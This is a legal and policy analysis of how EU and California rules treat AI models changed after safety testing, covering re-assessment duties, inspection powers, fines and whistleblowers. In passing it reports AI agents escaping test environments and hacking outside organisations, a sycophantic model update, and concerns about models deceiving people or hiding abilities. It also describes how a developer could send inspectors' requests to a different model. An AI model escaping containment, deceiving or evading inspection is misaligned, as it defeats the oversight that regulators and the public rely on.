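A material change triggers a full assessment, which normally includes tests by qualified evaluators independent of the developer. In principle, then, outside evaluators should test the model again after such a change. It is uncertain how much they would have to redo, because the developer can rely on parts of the old assessment that remain appropriate. The developer can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody suitable, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty.

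These evaluators need not come from a government institute. If CAISI or AISI tested the original model, the developer would include any available report from that testing in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality. After change (c), the Code would not require the developer to invite the same institute to test again.

Measure 3.5 requires the developer to keep giving outsiders access after release. An adequate number of independent evaluators must get free access to the developer's most capable version on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning text the model writes before an answer), and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

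This measure comes closer than anything else in the Code to testing the served model, but the developer still controls the comparison. The developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and may give them access through an API, and the measure does not require proof that their requests reach the same configuration as a customer's. It also covers only the most capable version, while most people may be using a cheaper one.

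The developer's own monitoring is somewhat broader because it must cover the model as it runs inside the developer's products. That would matter in a case like the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026, which did not affect the API.

### The exemption for models that are no more dangerous

The "similarly safe or safer" exemption in Appendix 2 relieves a developer of several of these duties at once. A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluators before or after release, no six-monthly updates and no published summary of its Model Report. The comparison is always with a "safe reference model", and Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for each systemic risk:

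1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, including a difference in safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

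For these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so it seems a developer can compare the version it serves today with the version it assessed in the spring. This resembles a test of equivalent behaviour, but it works in only one direction. A version that had become much worse at chemistry would pass, because its score would be lower than the reference's. That makes sense for a rule about danger, but it would not protect a hospital or bank that had chosen the earlier version for its accuracy.

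The second condition relies on benchmarks light enough to run on every new version, but these can miss a change in a model's character, as OpenAI's standard tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. The third condition could catch such a problem, but only if the developer already knew of it or could reasonably have expected it.

A reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. Models released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 also qualify if the developer knows them well and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. A reference model may therefore be one that nobody ever assessed under the Code. If a reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the duties it had skipped.

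### How the three changes fare

Change (c) is the easy case. Measure 7.6 lists further post-training as an example of what can materially alter capabilities, so a developer that knowingly made the model better at helping with cyberattacks would have to complete a full assessment before releasing the new version. It could then release that version under the old name. The new assessment would not necessarily have to involve the people who produced the earlier evidence.

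What the EU requires for change (a), the new misuse filter, depends on how the developer justified release in the Model Report. If the developer showed that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon even without safeguards, loosening the filter would leave that argument intact. If it instead conceded that the model could help and relied on the filter to prevent this, loosening the filter could undermine the justification and require a full assessment before release. Tightening the filter would not undermine the justification or require a full assessment. In any case, the developer must keep a detailed description of its safeguards up to date and give it to the AI Office on request.

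This works better than a simple identity duty, because developers can release repairs immediately but must wait before loosening safeguards in a dangerous way. However, it depends on the developer recognising which kind of change it is making. Developers may also be tempted by competition to loosen safeguards. Some of their safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them change their approach if rivals release dangerous models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office insisted that such clauses are for exceptional circumstances only and need their own safeguards.

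Change (b), the lower numerical precision, will probably fall outside this requirement. Rounding the weights seldom makes a model more capable, so a developer would have little reason to think its justification undermined, even though rounding might weaken the model's refusals. The Code does require lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points that the developer sets in its safety framework, based on things like elapsed time, training compute or user access. A developer could make a change of precision one of those points but does not have to.

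### Who decides that a change is material

The Code requires re-assessment after a material change, but the developer is the first to judge whether a change is "material", a term the chapter's glossary does not define. A developer that considers a change immaterial can release it without telling the AI Office, which may learn of it only from the next scheduled report or by asking the developer. If the Code had applied in April 2025, OpenAI could have released the sycophantic GPT-4o update this way.

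The developer's discretion has limits. The test is whether it had *reasonable grounds* to believe that its justification had failed, so an official can later ask what its staff knew and whether a careful company would have acted. The developer must keep track of its key decisions on risk for this kind of enquiry. It also can't easily avoid an update by dividing a large change into small ones, because changes are assessed against the justification in the last report, which stays the same until the developer updates it. Ten minor rounds of training can together undermine a justification that no single round would have undermined. The exception to the six-monthly update is stricter than the general rule, since it requires that capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, without limiting this to material changes.

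Much then depends on who in the company makes the judgement. Commitment 8 allows the head of research or product to be responsible for managing the risks, but one way of meeting it is to have another executive, who is responsible for neither area, support and monitor the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification and offers a checklist. A head of product with a launch date to meet has an incentive not to judge an update significant enough to delay, and a separate risk officer would help only if they saw the update in time.

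### Who is bound by the Code

Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was not on the list, and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on changes.

Signing the Code does not make it legally binding. The European Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that it may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

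Developers that have not signed the Code remain subject to Articles 53 and 55 and must show that they comply by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects them to explain their measures, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information than signatories, including about modifications throughout a model's life. But Measure 7.6 does not bind them, and Article 55 has no equally explicit rule that a developer must finish a full assessment before releasing a changed version. The Commission could argue that the duty of continuous assessment implies such a rule, since its guidelines call for thorough checks before key decisions. Those guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

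The Code's text appears not to have changed in 2026. In September, the Commission's page still presented the July 2025 version and mentioned no revision. The experts who led the drafting had asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The EU amended the AI Act itself in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes several changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create non-consensual sexual images, but it describes no changes to Articles 53 or 55.

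Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

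## What the EU can inspect and punish

The European Commission has held four powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The mildest is to demand documents (*Article 91*). It can also examine a model (*Article 92*), require the developer to restrict or withdraw it (*Article 93*), and impose fines (*Article 101*). None of the four articles mentions a served model that differs from the tested one, so the Commission would have to bring such a case under more general wording.

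### Documents and access

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that a developer keeps under Articles 53 and 55, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The additional information matters more here, because developers know much about their servers that no rule requires them to document. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may reply through lawyers but remains responsible for what they supply.

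Article 92 lets the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risk. Such an investigation may follow a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. The article allows access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which leaves open whether inspectors can see the weights.

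The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access to AI models the Commission can request. It has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may extend to the weights, the infrastructure hosting the model, and the system's internal state while it is answering. Inspectors may also modify that internal state. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

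Two further provisions would help inspectors who suspect a swap. The developer must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may require it to stop logging the inspectors' access. A developer that could recognise the inspectors' requests could send those requests to a different model from the one its customers get. Switching off the logs makes this harder, but the developer would still know which account it had given the inspectors. Access to the hosting infrastructure is a better protection because it lets inspectors see which files the servers have loaded.

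The AI Office's staff may carry out the evaluation, or the Commission may appoint independent experts. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with this or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. An outside evaluator that tested the model before release would know the tested version best, but its contract with the developer could count against its independence.

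### Orders and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there) or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may also request safeguards. A developer that ignores any of these requests risks a fine.

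The first of these omits Article 55, which contains the duty to keep assessing systemic risk. If a developer had changed its model without a proper assessment, the Commission could fine it for infringing Article 55, but apparently could not require new safeguards unless an evaluation had raised serious concern. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model if doing so is necessary and appropriate, even without such an evaluation.

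Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told the news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 contradicts the first claim. The implementing regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an infringement on a first look at the evidence. Scannell also said that a restricted model might remain available on the internet. This point is stronger, especially for models whose weights anyone can download.

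Article 93 could also create a duty for a single developer to serve the same model that regulators tested. If, during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer could, for example, promise to serve only versions that the AI Office had examined. The Commission cannot impose that promise under this provision, but a developer facing the withdrawal of its model might well prefer to offer it.

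Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €20 billion the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

- it infringed the Act;
- it ignored a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
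- it failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- it refused access for an evaluation.

Breaking the Code of Practice is not itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that a signatory's breach also infringed the Act.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act from the day of the infringement, or from the day a continuous infringement ended. Each step in the investigation restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Commission's regulation allows it to reopen the case of a developer it has cleared if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

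### A hypothetical inquiry

Suppose a signatory of the Code released a model in March 2026. In its Model Report, the developer accepts the risk of cyberattacks because the model fails most of a set of difficult hacking tasks. In September, a software company that builds on the model finds that the model, still under the same name, now completes many of those tasks. The company suspects change (c), post-training that has made the model more capable. It complains through a channel for businesses in its position, one of several that the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes. Someone working at the developer could use a separate whistleblower tool.

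The AI Office would probably begin with Article 91. It could ask for the Model Report and its updates, a dated list of every version served since March, the records of any later training, and an explanation of why the developer saw no need for a new assessment. A signatory should have some of this ready, because Measure 10.1 of the Code requires it to keep up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, integration into products, evaluations and safeguards, and to keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the minimum retention period as ten years, which is longer than the usual five-year time limit on fines.

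Neither the Act nor the Code requires the evidence that would settle the matter most directly.

| Evidence | Must the signatory have kept it? | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report and updates | Yes | What the developer told the AI Office about each version |
| Descriptions of evaluations and safeguards | Yes | What the developer tested and how it limited the risks |
| Key decisions on systemic risk | Yes | Whether staff considered the change, and why they went ahead |
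| The weights that evaluators tested | No | Whether today's weights are the same |
| A hash of those weights, made at the time | No, for a hosted model | Whether a saved copy is the version that evaluators tested |
| Serving logs that identify the weights | No | Which version answered customers on a given day |

If the answers were inadequate, the AI Office could move to an evaluation under Article 92. Inspectors with access to the hosting infrastructure could compute a hash of the weights now in use, but they would need something to compare it with. The developer might produce a saved copy from March. Matching hashes would show that the two files were identical, but the inspectors would have only the developer's word that the saved file was the tested model.

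If inspectors had no reliable copy of the original model, they could repeat the tests described in the Model Report. If the model completed 10% of the hacking tasks in March and completes 60% now, something has almost certainly changed, though not necessarily the weights, since new tools or more computing per answer can also raise a score. A rise from 10% to 13% could be chance. The AI Office would learn more from the comparison about the model's risk than about whether it was the same model.

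It is harder to establish which model the developer served in the past. If the developer restored the March version before the inspectors arrived, full access to its servers would show only that the right model was running that day. The AI Office would then have to rely on training records, internal messages, former staff and any outputs the complaining company had saved. It could demand serving logs if the developer had kept them, but Article 91 does not explicitly require a developer to recreate records it never made. The Act is stricter about high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or credit. Under Article 21, reproduced in the online guide *EU AI Act*, authorities can obtain the logs that those systems generate automatically, as far as the developer controls them. The chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent provision for logs.

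EU law allows developers to change their models, so even conclusive evidence of a swap would not prove an infringement. The Commission would still have to show that the developer had neglected its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The March report would help it do so, because the developer had relied on the model's failure at hacking and had reasonable grounds to reconsider once the model began to succeed.

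A false answer would be easier to punish. Early in the inquiry, the AI Office could ask whether the weights behind the model's name had been the same every day since March. If the developer said yes and its training records later showed otherwise, the Commission could fine it for supplying misleading information. The Commission would have to show that the developer had been at least negligent, but not that the change had made anything more dangerous. Asking a precise question would therefore partly make up for the lack of a duty to disclose, though only after someone had become suspicious.

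### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first prominent cases concern models that escaped during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Reuters journalist Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began.

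By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the escapes. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The scientific panel contributed questions, which the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes. They covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

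On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would mean the Commission was considering a fine. It would give investigators little new access, because the implementing regulation already lets them use their powers under Articles 91 to 93 before proceedings open.

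According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will affect whether developers take the Code seriously. The reported questions about the escapes do not cover whether customers received the tested model. The wider round of requests comes somewhat closer, since it covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, according to a speech by the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, quoted by Constantin.

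### Whether the Act reaches pre-release testing

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the escapes. Article 2(8), as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. On this reading, the Act does not cover an unreleased model in a developer's test environment, even if the test goes badly wrong.

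One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model attacking another company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. But neither company set out to conduct a real-world test. The Commission's reply is that a developer's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. It intends to decide case by case, which Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, considers too uncertain. Virkkunen, though, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

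MLex described OpenAI's two models as unreleased, but The Next Web reported that one of them was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the market, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for that model.

The exemption should matter much less for a model that the public already uses. Later training does not legally create a new model, so a developer preparing change (c) is working on one that is already on the market. The exemption also should not let a developer withhold its records of tests from before the first release, because the documentation it must keep for a released model includes testing.

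### The AI Office's staff

Inspecting weights and servers requires engineers who understand both. In mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. The Next Web reported that the enforcing unit had 36 staff. Even the higher figure amounts to little more than one person per company that received a request, and the unit has other work.

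Earlier in the year, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had not yet appointed a head of the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. By August it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to the adviser's post. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had said they wanted a safety unit of 100. Outside experts can make up some of the shortfall in an individual evaluation, but the Office's own staff must first notice that a model may have changed.

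## California's SB 53 and similar state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a model, and another when they release a "substantially modified" version. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Each large developer must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial, but the law does not require anyone to keep serving the model that evaluators tested. State officials lack the European Commission's power to examine a model, but they can hold a developer to its published promises, which may do more than the reporting duty to keep a test result valid.

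### Who must publish, and when

Under SB 53, a *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total. A model originally trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore come under the law partway through its life if later post-training used another 2 × 10²⁵, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. A company that trains a frontier model is a *frontier developer*. If it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a *large frontier developer* and has further duties.

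Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card containing the required information satisfies the reporting requirement.

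SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The required summaries would not cover a test for flattery, like the one OpenAI lacked when it updated GPT-4o.

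None of the listed items identifies a version of the model, so the report need not include a hash of the weights or name the checkpoint that outside evaluators used. Giving evaluators access to a model does not trigger the duty to publish, because SB 53 does not count access as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

### What counts as "substantially modified"

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must explain how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers need no framework, so they have neither a statutory definition nor one of their own. An earlier California law on training data also applies again after a "substantial modification", but SB 53 does not adopt that law's meaning. The Department of Technology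 must recommend updates to three of SB 53's definitions every year, but all three concern which models and companies the law covers, not what counts as a substantial modification.

In court, the developer would probably argue that the Legislature let companies set the threshold. The Attorney General could reply that the framework only has to describe the developer's method, while the duty to publish a report is in a separate provision whose words have their ordinary meaning. The Legislature's instruction to construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes supports the Attorney General's reading. Even so, a court might hesitate to penalise a company that had published a sensible criterion and followed it.

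The phrase matters most when a developer keeps the old name, as in the running example, because developers who change the name usually publish a new system card anyway.

Change (c), the post-training that raises the model's capability, is the most likely to count as substantial, but two frameworks could both cover the required topic and treat this change differently. If a developer's framework calls a model substantially modified only when it enters a higher risk category, the model could become much better at hacking without needing a new report, as long as it stayed below the next threshold. Another developer might promise a report after any training that measurably raises a dangerous capability, and would have to publish one for the same change.

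If change (c) does require a report, the developer can publish it and release the new version on the same day. SB 53 itself requires only disclosure here. The developer must assess the new version first only if its framework calls for it, because the report summarises the assessments done under that framework.

Developers are unlikely to treat change (b), the lower numerical precision, as substantial, and few would publish a report about it. The filter updated in change (a) may or may not be part of the model. SB 53 defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", which might include the filters around the weights, but the rest of the definition, which refers to training on broad data, fits the trained model better. If a developer promised the filter in its framework as protection against a catastrophic risk, removing it breaks the framework, whether or not the removal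 modifies the model.

A developer may also amend the framework, and has 30 days to publish a material amendment and the reasons for it. The developer could therefore narrow its criterion for a substantial modification and release a changed model without a report, and the public might not learn of the new criterion until weeks later. The Attorney General could still argue that the change was substantial in the ordinary sense.

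### When "we tested this model" becomes enforceable

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a large developer's system card reports that outside evaluators tested the model and found that it could not help anyone build a biological weapon. If the evaluators tested only an early checkpoint, and the developer knew that the final model was more capable, the claim could be misleading from the start. The developer could avoid the problem by stating which version the evaluators tested, as xAI did when it disclosed that outsiders had tested an early snapshot of Grok 4.20. The ban on misleading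 statements thus gives developers a reason to disclose that the tested and final models differ, even though the transparency report need not mention it.

Suppose the claim was accurate in March, the developer makes change (c) in June, and the old card stays online. It is unclear whether leaving a statement in place counts as "making" it again, particularly if the card is dated. A September sales brochure that describes the model as tested is easier to judge, because it is a new statement about the product then on offer. The employee who wrote it might not have known about the retraining, and so might have acted in good faith. The Attorney General could still argue that the company acted unreasonably by repeating a safety claim without asking its engineers which version customers were getting.

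These bans cover only claims about catastrophic risk, so they would not apply to an accuracy score for legal research, for example. The misleading part of a claim must also be material, so evaluating a slightly different configuration would not violate the bans if the difference did not affect that risk.

The duty to comply with the framework can go further than the ban on false statements. A developer that promises in its framework to repeat its tests after any significant gain in capability, and then makes change (c) without testing, has broken SB 53 even if it never said anything about testing that change. The state can therefore enforce a re-assessment duty that the company wrote for itself. As with the conditions in an EU Model Report, though, a vague promise commits the company to very little.

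An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

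*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it meant to require those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests.

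Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. That objection seems right, since a framework offers little protection if the company that wrote it can decide what unclear wording means when it releases a model. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

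### Penalties and sources of information

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that SB 53 requires;
- makes one of the forbidden statements;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer or evaluator who discovered a swapped model could not sue for it. The penalty clause also does not cover smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish reports and avoid false statements.

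A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover. The total penalty under SB 53 therefore depends largely on how a court counts violations, which the law leaves open. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on the severity and duration of a breach. The statute mentions severity but not duration, and a single missing report might count as one violation however long it stays missing.

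California receives little information that would show a model has changed. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Unauthorised modification of the weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer's own decision to change a model is not an incident, and neither is a tampered system prompt like Grok's in 2025, unless it leads to one of the listed harms.

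Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models. These summaries could alert officials to a new capability before customers see it, but the law requires no similar regular summary for models customers already use.

An employee may be the most likely source of evidence that a developer is serving a different model from the one regulators tested. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Employees may report their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send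 monthly updates to the person who made the report.

However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who loads weights onto servers may not qualify, despite knowing exactly when the weights changed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. "Illusion" overstates the problem, because SB 53 preserves the general protection in California's Labor Code for any employee who reports a violation of law. The engineer could rely on that protection to report a false statement about testing, but it would help less with reporting a dangerous change that broke no law.

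### Inspection and the missing audits

SB 53 does not authorize the state to test a model, examine its weights or demand server logs. It also does not require developers to keep the tested weights or a record of which version they served. Its only record-keeping rule requires developers who redact a published document to keep the unredacted version for five years.

Before SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Those audits could have given an outsider a regular opportunity to check on developers. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. On 9 July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would follow the experts' "trust, but verify" approach. A draft of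 SB 53 would have made developers publish the results of third-party evaluations, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

Drafts of SB 53 also contained an audit requirement, which was removed before the law was enacted. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists further amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, and final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the law lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The earlier veto must also have encouraged caution. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". The enacted law requires a large developer to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer may report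 that they were not involved at all.

The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They present SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own risk management and disclosing the evidence behind it, and government bodies gaining the power to verify their claims.

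ARI's description fits the text of the law better, at least for a changed model. An official can compare two published documents, but SB 53 provides no way to compare either with the model on a server. The Carnegie writers themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.) They also list the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk. For a changed model this may be the most important choice, because a framework that precisely defines "substantially modified" would give the Attorney General something definite to enforce.

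### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta can use his ordinary investigative powers where SB 53 provides none. He announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and sued on 16 November (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026, for the subpoena).

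The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still be relevant to the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so the state can base a claim under it on a breach of another statute, and SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws. The older laws also allow court orders to stop harmful conduct, which SB 53's penalty clause does not. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants an order to stop the risky activities as well as money.

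Bonta's complaint concerns models in testing rather than a product that changed after testing. It alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

Part of the case could still matter for claims about served models. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. If a court accepts that such assurances can be a deceptive business practice, a developer that advertised an outdated test result could face a similar claim, even if no catastrophic risk was involved. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

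The investigation also shows that a subpoena may produce little. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. An investigator seeking serving logs might have to wait for a court order.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it originally opposed, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

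### New York, Illinois and federal law

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups all three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could do all of this and still replace the model that evaluators had tested.

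When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a repeat offender would risk a larger penalty than under SB 53. She also announced an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. A permanent office could build up knowledge of how each company's models change, whereas California's Attorney General must learn this case by case. Developers generally offer the same model nationwide, so the state with the strictest rule on modified versions may in practice set the standard for the others.

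Congress could displace these laws. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, but Barmann reports that the comprehensive AI bill before Congress had not passed by mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Office of Emergency Services can already designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers may follow instead of the state's, if it is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it violates SB 53.

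SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a federal testing agreement barred a developer from revealing the extent of government evaluators' involvement, the developer could argue that it may leave this out of its transparency report. Whether the argument succeeded would depend on the agreement's terms and on whether a court considered it a contract.

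## US federal testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

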